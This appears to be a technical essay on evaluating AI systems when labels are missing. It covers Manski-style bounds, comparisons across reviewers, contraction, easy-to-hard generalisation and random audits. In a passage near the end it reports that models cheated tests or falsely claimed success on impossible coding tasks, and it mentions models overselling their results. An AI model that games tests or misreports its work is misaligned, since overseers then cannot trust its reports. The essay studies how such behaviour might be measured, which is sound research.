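Weighting and Heckman's model each give a single figure that relies on an assumption about the missing labels. A team can instead calculate the whole range of figures consistent with the labels it has. The economist Charles Manski began developing this approach, known as *partial identification*, in 1989.

### Worst-case bounds

Accuracy is lowest if every unlabelled answer is wrong and highest if every one is right:

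P(R = 1, y = 1) ≤ E[y] ≤ P(R = 1, y = 1) + P(R = 0)

In the running example, this gives:

| Tasks | Labelled and right | No label | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 684 of 800 | 80 | 85.5% | 95.5% | 95% |
| Hard | 15 of 200 | 180 | 7.5% | 97.5% | 50% |
| All | 699 of 1,000 | 260 | 69.9% | 95.9% | 86% |

The two limits come from counting all missing labels as failures and then counting them all as passes, as in the earlier comparison of default outcomes. The true figure lies between them if the recorded labels are correct.

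The width of the range equals the share of cases without a label, so reviewing more tasks wouldn't narrow it if the same share stayed unlabeled. The range for hard tasks contains the whole range for easy ones, so these labels don't establish that the system does worse on hard tasks.

Wide bounds can still settle some decisions. Whatever the missing labels are, the system passes if the required accuracy is 65% and fails if it is 97%. If the required accuracy is 90%, the result depends on the missing labels.

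Each new label narrows the range for overall accuracy by 0.1 points whether the task is easy or hard, so the team might as well start with the cheapest labels. For other questions, some missing labels are more valuable than others. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives bounds on the average loss among the worst outcomes and ranks missing labels by how much each would narrow those bounds relative to its cost.

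### What the labelled data can't show

The team could report a single figure if it knew that its labels were missing at random, but the labels can't show this. Each row below is a possible account of the 200 hard tasks:

| Right answers among the 180 unlabelled | Accuracy on hard tasks | Chance of a label if right | Chance of a label if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% | 100% | 2.7% |
| 85 (the truth) | 50% | 15% | 5% |
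| 135 (missing at random) | 75% | 10% | 10% |
| 180 | 97.5% | 7.7% | 100% |

All four accounts lead to the team's record of 15 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 180 blanks. More generally, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) state in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that if labels are yes-or-no and nothing restricts how cases get them, every way of filling in the missing ones fits the observed data. Molenberghs and colleagues proved in 2008 that any model with labels missing not at random has a counterpart, with labels missing at random, that fits the observed data equally well, so a good fit is no evidence that labels are missing at random.

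*Sensitivity analysis* asks how badly an assumption would have to fail before a conclusion changed. Suppose the team accepts that its unlabelled easy answers are like the labelled ones. If q is the share of unlabelled hard answers that are right, overall accuracy is

77.5% + 18% × q

The claim that accuracy is at least 90% is true only if q is at least 69%. Labelled hard answers are right 75% of the time, so the claim would fail if the unlabelled ones were slightly worse. A claim of at least 80% is much safer, because it fails only if q is below 14%. The true value of q is 47%, so accuracy is above 80% but below 90%.

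The team can also express these thresholds as the odds that a correct answer to a hard task gets a label, divided by the odds that an incorrect one does. The 90% claim fails if this ratio is above 1.3, while the 80% claim fails only if it is above 18.6. If people who know the reviewers put the ratio between 1 and 5, overall accuracy is between 84% and 91%. That range is much narrower than the worst-case bounds, but it relies on their judgement.

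### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose the team has another 200 hard tasks and randomly assigns 200 of the 400 to its usual reviewers and the rest to a second reviewer. The second reviewer labels 120 of its 200 tasks, and 60 of the labelled answers are right. The other 80 answers could all be wrong or all be right, so between 30% and 70% of the 200 answers are right. The two sets of tasks differ only by chance, so this range applies to both.

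Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give the general rule. For each kind of case x, calculate the worst-case bounds separately for each reviewer z, then keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit:

max over z of P(R = 1, y = 1 | x, z) ≤ P(y = 1 | x) ≤ min over z of [P(R = 1, y = 1 | x, z) + P(R = 0 | x, z)]

They prove that every value in this range is compatible with the data, so narrowing it further requires more labels or another assumption. With the new range for hard tasks, overall accuracy in the running example is between 74.4% and 90.4%. Apart from sampling error, this rules out the team's reported 94.5%. The weighted estimate of 91.0% is also just outside the range, though with 200 tasks per reviewer that could easily be due to chance.

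Two reviewers together can also give tighter bounds than either gives alone. Suppose one is good at confirming right answers and labels 90% of those but only 10% of the wrong ones, while the other is good at finding mistakes and does the reverse. If half of all answers are right, each reviewer labels half of the tasks. The first reviewer's labels put the share of right answers between 45% and 95%, and the second's put it between 5% and 55%. The share must lie in both ranges, so it is between 45% and 55%.

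Comparing reviewers can also reveal that labels are not missing at random. If they were, hard answers labelled by either the usual reviewers or the second reviewer would be right equally often, apart from chance. In the running example, 75% of the hard answers labelled by the usual reviewers are right, compared with 50% of those labelled by the second reviewer. The evidence is fairly weak because the usual reviewers labelled only 20 hard answers, but no amount of data from them alone could have provided it.

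### When the comparison is valid

Statisticians call reviewer assignment an *instrument* when it meets three conditions, one of which is that assignment is random among cases with the same recorded features. If the second reviewer gets the hard tasks that look most promising, the 30% to 70% range describes only those tasks.

Exact estimates also require reviewers to check different shares of the cases. Bounds can narrow even when the shares are equal, as they did for the two reviewers who each checked half of the tasks.

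Finally, the choice of reviewer must not affect the outcome in any other way. Chen, Li and Mao take this for granted because they assume that any recorded label is the true one. That is reasonable for loans because a borrower repays or defaults whichever officer approved the loan. In annotation, the label is often the reviewer's own verdict, so a reviewer who approves bad answers raises the lower limit above what the evidence supports. In code review, a strict reviewer may also get the author to fix the code, so the version that users receive depends on who reviewed it. Judging the version first submitted would avoid this.

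If one reviewer's lower bound is well above another's upper bound, at least one of the conditions must have failed. But overlapping bounds don't prove that the conditions hold.

### Getting an exact figure

With a stronger assumption, differences between reviewers give a single figure. In Chen, Li and Mao's formula,

P(y = 1 | x) = Cov(R × y, z | x) / Cov(R, z | x)

With two reviewers, the estimate is the difference between the shares of tasks they label as right, divided by the difference between the shares they label at all. For the hard tasks, it gives (30% − 7.5%) / (60% − 10%) = 45%, which is close to the true 50%.

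The formula is exact only if the gap between the reviewers' labelling rates is the same for right and wrong answers. Here the second reviewer labels 60% of both, while the usual reviewers label 15% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so the gaps are 45 and 55 points. If the second reviewer had labelled 65% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, both gaps would have been 50 points and the formula would have given 50%.

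The assumption also holds if the recorded features include everything useful for predicting the label, or if the unrecorded factors that influence reviewers are unrelated to those that influence the label. Chen, Li and Mao think the assumption will often fail in practice.

It can fail badly when reviewers differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* describes an invented court in which each judge hears 600 negligent people and 400 diligent ones. The most accurate judge finds 95% of the negligent and 5% of the diligent liable, while the least accurate finds 55% of the negligent and 45% of the diligent liable. Overall, the most accurate judge finds 59% of people liable and the least accurate finds 51%, so the most accurate judge looks slightly stricter.

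Suppose two reviewers label wrong and right answers at those rates. The exact formula gives an accuracy of (2% − 18%) / (59% − 51%), or minus 200%. The bounds from the same reviewers are 18% to 43%, which include the true accuracy of 40%. A team would notice that minus 200% is impossible, but a smaller violation could produce a wrong figure that looks reasonable.

Chen, Li and Mao also train classifiers using either the exact formula or the bounds. For a yes-or-no label with bounds l and u, the second method gives each kind of case the weight

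max(2u − 1, 0) + min(2l − 1, 0)

A positive weight pushes the classifier towards predicting "right" and a negative one towards "wrong". In the running example, easy tasks get a weight of 0.91. Hard tasks get 0.10 with the usual reviewers' bounds. Their weight is 0 when the range is 30% to 70%, because both predictions then have the same worst case.

They tested these methods on 10,459 approved home loans with known repayment outcomes. They assigned each loan at random to one of ten simulated officers and hid the outcomes of loans that the officer refused. Weighting by recorded features did about as well as training on the labelled loans without weights. Their own methods did better, especially the one based on bounds, and the improvement grew as unrecorded factors influenced the officers more. The bounds worked better than the exact formula even in simulations where the formula's assumption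 held, perhaps because the ratio in the formula is hard to estimate.

### Judges, bail and contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* also introduces *contraction*, a way to compare an algorithm with human decision-makers. It starts with the most lenient judge's cases, because they have the most known outcomes. The algorithm then chooses which of the defendants that judge released to detain, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge.

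Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to return to court. A stricter judge hears 100 similar cases and releases 70 defendants, of whom 12 fail to return. To compare an algorithm with the stricter judge, an analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 and treats the 20 whom the algorithm rates riskiest as if they had been detained. If 10 of those 20 failed to return, 8 failures remain among the other 70. At the same release rate, the algorithm has 8 failures and the stricter judge has 12.

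The analyst knows the outcomes for all 70 because the lenient judge released them. Contraction allows judges to use unrecorded information, as long as cases were assigned to judges at random. But it can't test a release rate above 90% in this example, since that would mean releasing people whose outcomes are unknown. It also keeps the lenient judge's 10 detentions, some of which the algorithm might not have chosen, so it tests the judge and the algorithm together. This matters less when the lenient judge detains very few people.

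In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, along with other methods, to study what an algorithm could achieve in bail decisions. In one simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. A court couldn't have both gains in full, because each requires using the algorithm differently.

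Judges might have had good reasons to depart from the algorithm, such as particular concern about violent crime or racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. They also found that a court could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. In a later paper, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct, according to the Courthouse News article *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

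The figure for crime is easier to check by contraction than the one for jailing, because contraction can test a large fall in jailing only if some judges already release that many people. Otherwise, the analyst has to assume something about defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that bail adds another complication, because a defendant may or may not pay the amount a judge sets. Whether anyone sees the outcome therefore depends partly on money, and an algorithm that recommended release without bail would change who goes free.

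A software project could use contraction to test an AI reviewer. It would take the changes that its most permissive maintainer merged and have the AI reject more of them, until the merge rate matched that of a stricter maintainer. Then it would compare how often the remaining changes later caused bugs with how often the stricter maintainer's merged changes did. This works only if the project assigned changes to maintainers at random.

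### Comparing two systems

A team can sometimes find out which of two systems is better without knowing how good either is. Suppose both give yes-or-no answers on 1,000 cases, of which 260 have no label. On the labelled cases, system B gets 50 more right than system A. The two systems give the same answer on 230 of the unlabelled cases, so those can't affect the comparison. The other 30 can change B's lead by at most 30 in either direction. B is ahead by between 20 and 80 cases, even though each system's accuracy is known only to within a 26-point range.

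*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) tested this idea in 108 comparisons. The candidate models disagreed on an average of about 21% of cases, and labels for those cases alone were enough to identify the most accurate model every time. Choosing between models that may decline to answer when unsure required labels for a further 41–42% of the cases.

Liu, Molinari and Velez extend the comparison to accuracy and fairness. They consider an algorithm that makes yes-or-no decisions about people from two groups. They measure its error rate in each group and the difference in how often the groups get a "yes". An algorithm is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no other algorithm improves on one of these three measures without doing worse on another. The fairness measure depends only on the decisions, so missing labels affect only the two error rates.

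To test an existing algorithm, Liu, Molinari and Velez fill in every missing label with that algorithm's own decision. This is the most generous assumption to it, because it then makes no mistakes on unlabelled cases. If another algorithm is still more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, it is better whatever the missing labels are. The paper also shows how to construct such an algorithm and calculate the largest improvement in accuracy it can guarantee both groups. If none exists, the data can't rule out that the existing algorithm is already on the frontier.

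Under US employment law, a selection procedure that puts one group at a disadvantage can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests. Employers see job performance only for the people they hire, but this method could help show in court that such an alternative exists even without performance data for the people they rejected.

The method applies to yes-or-no outcomes and requires some labelled examples of each outcome for every kind of case. If labels are missing at random and overlap holds, weighting can recover the whole frontier, including for other measures of accuracy and fairness. The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026, and its applications to real data are still in progress.

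### When experts consistently agree

Comparing reviewers is useful when they make different choices about which cases to check. De-Arteaga and colleagues' method, described earlier, uses the cases where experts consistently make the same decision and treats that decision as the label. The two approaches can work on different parts of the same dataset.

If call workers almost never pass on a certain kind of report, the data are consistent with any share of the children in those reports being in danger, from none to all. The method replaces this range with its lower end by assuming that none are in danger.

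De-Arteaga and colleagues state in their 2018 paper that the expert's decision must be based on a prediction of the outcome. A worker who screens out a report because the child seems safe is making such a prediction. An annotator who skips a proof because it is too long to check isn't predicting whether the proof is right, so even perfect agreement to skip it is no evidence about the label. In code review, maintainers' agreement to leave a change unreviewed is some evidence that the change works if they looked at it and judged it harmless, but not if nobody had time to look.

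Experts who predict the outcome may still share a bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this in their later paper, using vital signs from real emergency patients and 20 simulated experts who decided whom to prioritise. The recorded outcome was hospitalisation, which captured only some of the patients who needed priority. They compared a model trained only on that outcome with one that also used consistent expert decisions:

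| Simulated experts | AUROC, recorded outcomes only | AUROC, with consistent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Often wrong about one kind of patient | 0.796 | 0.858 to 0.860 |
| Half of them reject all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All reject 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One sees 95% of women and rejects them all | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All reject all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method copies a decision only when it is at least 95% predictable and doesn't depend on one or two experts. It therefore copied little of the weaker or less widely shared biases, but much of the bias in the last row. These simulations had a recorded outcome for every patient, so they test the method's response to bias more directly than its ability to replace missing labels.

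With real data, nobody can measure the error in the last row because the true need for priority is unknown. The researchers suggest checking how much the method changes the gap in priority rates between groups. The gap changed by 59 percentage points when all experts rejected all women, and by 10 to 21 points in the other three biased settings. A large change is a reason to investigate, but it can also mean the method has corrected an unfair outcome measure.

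A small error rate in the accepted labels can make a team far too confident in its estimate. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) estimates dollar totals from administrative texts. It accepts confident machine labels as true and has a more reliable reader check a sample of the remaining texts. In one test, the method accepted 98% of the dollars with an error of 2.6%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true total at most 8% of the time, and never did when the sample had 75 or more texts. Checking more of the remaining texts narrowed the intervals but did not correct the accepted labels.

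A team that relies on experts' agreement could allow for the experts' mistakes by reporting accuracy as a range. If experts agree on 10% of the cases and the team thinks they are wrong about at most a fifth of those, the overall accuracy is uncertain by 2 points, instead of the 10 points it would be if those cases were treated as unknown. The team still has to justify the figure of a fifth.

### What to record

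Chen, Li and Mao's method needs four pieces of information about each case: its features, the reviewer assigned to it, whether it got a label, and the label if there is one. Code projects and annotation companies would have to keep records that they often discard:

| Record | Code review | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases without a label | Changes merged or closed without review | Skipped, flagged and discarded tasks |
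| Features before review | Size, files changed, author, use of AI | Prompt, topic, length, language |
| Assigned reviewer | The person the project asked first | The person who first received the task |
| Assignment rule | Rotation, code ownership or free choice | Annotator group and routing rule |
| Outcome | Later bugs, or a verdict on the first version | Every vote, before any filtering |

The log has to include both the original assignment and the eventual reviewer. If a busy reviewer passes difficult changes to a colleague, the colleague's cases are no longer a random sample. Many projects send changes to whoever knows the code best, or let reviewers choose, so comparisons between their reviewers would partly reflect differences between the changes. A project could fix this by rotating assignments among people qualified to review the same files.

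Annotation companies often have many people doing similar work, so random assignment is easier for them. Some tasks need specialists, as HelpSteer3's coding tasks did, but a company could still assign tasks at random within each group of specialists. The analyst would then compare annotators only within each group. Outsiders mostly can't make these comparisons with public preference data because the datasets often lack routing logs.

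Each reviewer also needs enough cases. Suppose that 20 reviewers each get 50 tasks, and that with unlimited data they would all have a lower limit of 30%. By chance, the highest of the 20 estimated lower limits will be about 42% on average. Taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit therefore makes the range too narrow. Pooling reviewers who have similar habits reduces the problem if the team chooses the pools without looking at the results.

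None of these methods helps with the kinds of cases that no reviewer ever checks. The bounds for them are 0% to 100% for every reviewer, and the exact formula divides zero by zero. Contraction can't use them because even the most lenient decision-maker didn't observe their outcomes, and Liu, Molinari and Velez's method excludes them. Experts' agreement can supply a label, but then the answer depends entirely on assuming the experts are right. If 5% of a team's tasks are of these kinds, its range for overall accuracy will be at least 5 percentage points wide, however many reviewers it compares. To narrow the range without such an assumption, the team needs labels for some of those tasks, for example from a random audit.

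## Whether labels on easy cases are enough

When a model trained on easy tasks also does well on hard ones, researchers call it *easy-to-hard generalisation*. If developers could count on it, they might not need labels for the hard tasks.

Training on labels from easy tasks can work only if the same rule separates good answers from bad ones on easy and hard tasks. This is plausible in mathematics, since a step that is invalid in a short proof is also invalid in a long one. The rule may differ in software, where a small fix may only have to work but a large change also has to fit the rest of the program. The model also has to learn that rule rather than a shortcut that works only on easy tasks, and developers need labels on some hard tasks to check whether it has.

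Suppose a model that grades answers could learn to approve either answers with valid reasoning or answers that sound confident. If these two rules disagree about 1% of easy answers and 40% of hard ones, about 7 of 700 easy labels can distinguish the rules, compared with about 8 of 20 hard labels. If the rules always agree about easy answers, no number of easy labels can distinguish them.

### Early results

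Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave language models easy questions with answers and tested them on hard ones. They used four sets of science, mathematics and trivia questions, and defined difficulty in seven ways, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. The models saw up to ten examples in a prompt or trained on 160. The main measure was the share of the benefit of hard labels that easy labels gave:

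(easy − none) / (hard − none)

Hase and colleagues measured how much training on easy labels improves accuracy on hard questions, as a share of the improvement from training on hard labels. If a model scores 50% on hard questions with no labels, 58% after training on easy labels and 60% after training on hard ones, the share is 80%, even though the model trained on easy labels still gets 42% of the hard questions wrong. The shares they found were usually between 70% and 100%.

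Easy labels could even be the better choice. On college science questions, they gave better results than hard labels when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. But the benefit shrank as the difficulty gap grew. With examples in the prompt, the share on college questions was 74% for eighth-grade examples and 57% for third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues think that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has rather than teach it new skills. They couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions.

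Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, proposed that a model that grades solutions might carry over to hard problems better than a model that writes them. They trained reward models on the three easier levels of MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels, and used them to grade solutions at all levels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way got 34.0% of 500 test problems right, slightly more than the best earlier result from training on all levels. The paper's percentages imply these counts:

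| Problems | Right before reinforcement learning | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (levels 1–3) | 105 of 238 | 128 of 238 |
| Hard (levels 4–5) | 39 of 262 | 42 of 262 |
| All | 144 of 500 | 170 of 500 |

Only 3 of the 26 extra correct answers were on hard problems. With a different training algorithm that also used the hard problems, the model's correct answers on hard problems fell to 28.

The graders helped more when they chose among many attempts. With a 34-billion-parameter model and 1,024 attempts per problem, accuracy reached 52.5%, compared with 43–46% for a majority vote among 256 attempts. With this method, the advantage was larger on hard problems. The evidence that graders work on hard problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that training on their grades makes a model much better at solving them.

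Chess was an early exception. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles. The models improved on the test set overall, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better than without fine-tuning.

### Difficulty measured with thousands of models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested easy-to-hard transfer on a finer scale. They collected graded answers to six public benchmarks, with between 4,354 and 5,870 language models per benchmark, and estimated each question's difficulty by *item response theory*. Exam designers use this method to work out how hard questions are and how able students are from the same set of answers. In the version Kordi and colleagues used, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

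1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a model and a question in place of the two competitors. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −1 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2.

The benchmarks covered school science, mathematics, specialist knowledge and reasoning. Kordi and colleagues split each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. They did this with seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and compared the results with each model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

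Transfer was limited in both directions. Gains were largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group, and fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse on groups much easier or harder than that. On MMLU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge, training on the easiest group helped with other easy questions but not with the harder half. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest group reduced accuracy on easy questions. Fine-tuning on ARC, the school science benchmark, had almost no effect. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen models transferred moderately well across levels but Llama models mostly didn't.

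Some of this may come from the set-up. The smallest benchmark has 756 questions, so each group has about 76, which is few for training or testing. The hardest group may also contain many questions with wrong answer keys, because strong models that answer them correctly are marked wrong, which makes the questions look hard. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy planning tasks improved results on harder ones under every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning. Even then, transfer was close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different representation.

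The two studies also made different comparisons. Hase and colleagues compared easy labels with hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared training on one difficulty level with no training. On ARC, easy and hard examples were equally useful in the first study and had almost no benefit in the second. These results are compatible, because easy labels do as well as hard ones if neither adds anything. Kordi and colleagues' models had already learned to follow instructions, so they may have had less unused ability for easy examples to bring out.

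### Hard for people or hard for models

Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures of difficulty, which often correlate poorly with difficulty for models. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. Answer length correlated with it at 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro.

If how hard a question is for people were unrelated to how hard it is for models, the questions people find easy would be spread evenly over Kordi and colleagues' ten groups. A model trained on them would see questions at every level of difficulty for models, so its success on questions people find hard would be unsurprising. This could explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Models did worse on harder questions under every human measure that Hase and colleagues tried, and their seventh measure, based on models'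 own errors, gave similar results.

Labels are missing mostly on tasks that are hard for people, but whether training on the other tasks can make up for this may depend on how hard the unlabeled tasks are for models. If a team's hard-to-check tasks are no harder for models than its easy-to-check ones, labels on the easy ones may be enough. However, the team can't use item response theory to confirm that the hard-to-check tasks are no harder for models, because the method can't estimate a task's difficulty without graded answers.

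### Shortcuts

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when something other than the truth is easier for a model to pick up. In one method, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder material. They also tested methods that use no labels.

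In one test, the researchers added a note to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. In another test, they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, and nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no right answer, as about mathematics.

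The easy-trained probe's one success was in recognising malicious computer commands when nearly all the available examples were safe. It was the best method for this on a 70-billion-parameter model, with an AUROC of 0.87, but its AUROC on an 8-billion-parameter model was only 0.67. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, which could be either more or less prone to these shortcuts.

A right answer to an easy question doesn't show that the model used a rule that will carry over. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with few or unreliable rewards. Models whose rewards levelled off quickly gave correct answers that their reasoning didn't support, and they generalised poorly. Fine-tuning them on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning fixed much of this.

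### Unreliable labels on hard cases

A developer could accept labels for hard cases from people who often get them wrong, instead of leaving those cases unlabelled. Burns and colleagues studied this by training GPT-4, the student, on labels from a weak model about as capable as GPT-2. They measured how far the student closed the gap between the weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the student 75% and the correctly trained model 90%, the student has closed half the gap.

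On 22 language benchmarks, the student typically closed about half the gap, so it did more than copy its supervisor's mistakes. It closed nearly 80% when training also rewarded confidence in its own predictions. For the largest students, the training target became one-quarter the supervisor's label and three-quarters the student's own true-or-false prediction. If the supervisor gives a statement a 60% chance of being true and the student classifies it as false, the target is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 0% = 15%. This helps when the student's prediction is more accurate than the supervisor's label, but it also reinforces the student's own mistakes.

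Burns and colleagues also tried training only on the labels the weak model was most confident about, much as a team might keep only its easy cases. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70–80%.

Results were much worse when the student was a reward model for chatbot replies. Burns and colleagues also warn that their set-up may be too easy, because GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human-level work on these tasks, and no such text exists for abilities beyond human level. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students with weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels, and proposes learning which weak labels to trust.

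*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) extended the idea to models that write whole answers. Small models supplied both example answers and comparisons between answers, as did people working under time pressure in one experiment. The tasks were mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

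Supervised fine-tuning on the flawed examples still worked to some extent, and the larger model became more accurate than its supervisor. The researchers then trained it on the flawed comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to training a separate reward model. This added little or nothing and sometimes made the model worse, though DPO did help when the comparisons were based on the correct answers. Ye and colleagues think that with unreliable comparisons, letting DPO change the model a lot teaches it the supervisor's mistakes, but keeping the changes small leaves it unable to unlearn the errors it picked up from the examples.

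Using the same comparisons to repair the examples gave better results. The supervisor compares each example's original answer with one the model wrote and keeps whichever they prefer, and the model is then retrained on the new set. Suppose only the model's answer is right in 20% of cases, and only the original is right in 10%. A supervisor who picks the right answer 70% of the time will fix 14% of the examples and spoil 3%. Even one who guesses will fix 10% and spoil 5%, because the model's answers are better on average. If the model's answers are no better than the originals, guessing gains nothing.

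### From checkable to uncheckable tasks

Many hard-to-label tasks are open-ended ones, where no program can check the answer. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether training on checkable problems helps with these. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and whether an answer checker or a reward model did the grading. The last two columns show how often another language model preferred the trained model's replies to those of a reference model:

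| Prompts and grader | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects, answer checker | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on checkable mathematics produced 45% of the gain on AlpacaEval that training on conversation did, and 71% of the gain on Arena-Hard. A model trained on 46 times as many prompts scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, so more checkable data didn't close the gap. Training on conversation, however, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

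The best results still relied on people's labels for open-ended tasks, through the reward model. The judge's preferences may overlap with the reward model's, which would exaggerate the advantage. But the advantage on Arena-Hard remained when the scoring discounted length and formatting.

A capable teacher can make the difficulty of training problems almost irrelevant. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which a student model attempts problems and a teacher model scores every word or part of a word the student writes. Students learned as much from mathematics problems the teacher had failed all four times as from those it had always solved. Training on mathematics also improved their programming, mostly when teacher and student came from the same original model. But this method passes on an ability the teacher already has, so it can't replace labels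 for tasks that no existing model does well.

### Can success on a proxy be confirmed?

The researchers could measure transfer in these experiments because they could grade the hard tasks. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to questions that people can't reliably label, such as unsolved scientific problems.

Bowkis and colleagues turn this into a general objection. They distinguish the true task from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to grade. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether an AI model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent could become very good at the proxy by learning how those tests behave, including their flaws. People would have to judge its experiments to find out whether it had also become good at the true task, and their judgement of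 such research is unreliable.

Bowkis and colleagues apply the objection to the suggestion that training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will generalise to the rest. They cite a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for this suggestion. Models write well even though no program can check good writing, which could seem to support the suggestion. They answer that people can judge writing reliably, so models probably learned to write well from direct feedback.

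A few labels on hard cases may not be enough either, if reviewers chose which cases to label. In the running example, a grader that approved every answer would be right on 75% of the labelled hard tasks but only 50% of all hard tasks.

The best reply is to measure transfer on problems whose answers the researchers know and the model doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after the model's training data ends. Developers could also train a model on each level of difficulty and test it on every higher one, as Hase and colleagues did when they compared third-grade and eighth-grade examples. If transfer declined slowly and predictably in many fields, developers could reasonably expect some transfer one level beyond the hardest one with labels.

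This works best when labels arrive late, as they do for a proof that experts take a year to check. It is weaker for questions that never get a reliable answer. Finished projects are also a selected group, because they include only work that people managed to complete and evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues therefore also call for a theory of generalisation good enough to predict transfer without testing it, but no such theory exists yet.

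### Ability and honesty

Most of these experiments measure whether a model's answers to hard questions are right. Burns and colleagues distinguish this from honesty, which means reporting what the model believes. Suppose two systems each get 100 of 200 hard tasks right. One reports its failures, and the other reports success every time. Both are 50% accurate, but the first system's reports of success are always true, while the second's are true half the time.

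A model trained on labels for easy tasks may carry its ability over to hard tasks but not its honesty. A model that succeeds on 95% of easy tasks rarely has a failure to admit, so labels on those tasks contain little evidence about how it should behave when it fails. The overselling described earlier also seems to be worst on hard tasks.

Some of the experiments come closer to measuring conduct, but none of this work measures intent. Ye and colleagues included safe instruction-following, though they scored it by how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to reference answers. Canavan and colleagues tried to detect what a model represents as true, but they didn't consider models that might deliberately interfere with such methods.

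Developers can use impossible tasks to label honesty without grading difficult work, because any claim of success is false. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. A developer could train a model to admit failure on simple impossible tasks and then test it on complicated ones. This would directly measure whether honest reporting transfers, although a false claim could still be a mistake rather than a lie.

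## Random audits and other ways to get the missing labels

A team can't confirm how well a system does on hard tasks without labels for some of them. It can get these labels from an *audit sample*, which it chooses by a known random rule. It labels every case in the sample, including the hard ones.

### Auditing the unlabelled cases

In the running example, 260 of the 1,000 tasks have no label. Suppose the team draws 65 of them at random and has reviewers work on each one until they can tell whether the answer is right. About 40 of the answers will be right. Each audited task represents four unlabelled ones, so the team estimates that 160 of the 260 are right. Adding the 699 answers already known to be right gives 859 out of 1,000, or 86%, which matches the true accuracy. The 95% margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points.

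Weighting by difficulty gave 91.0% because it treated unlabelled hard answers as similar to labelled ones. The audit doesn't need that assumption because a random number generator picks the tasks, giving every unlabelled task a 25% chance of selection whether its answer is right or wrong. Among the 260 originally unlabelled tasks, the labels still missing after the audit are missing completely at random, so the team can ignore why its reviewers skipped them.

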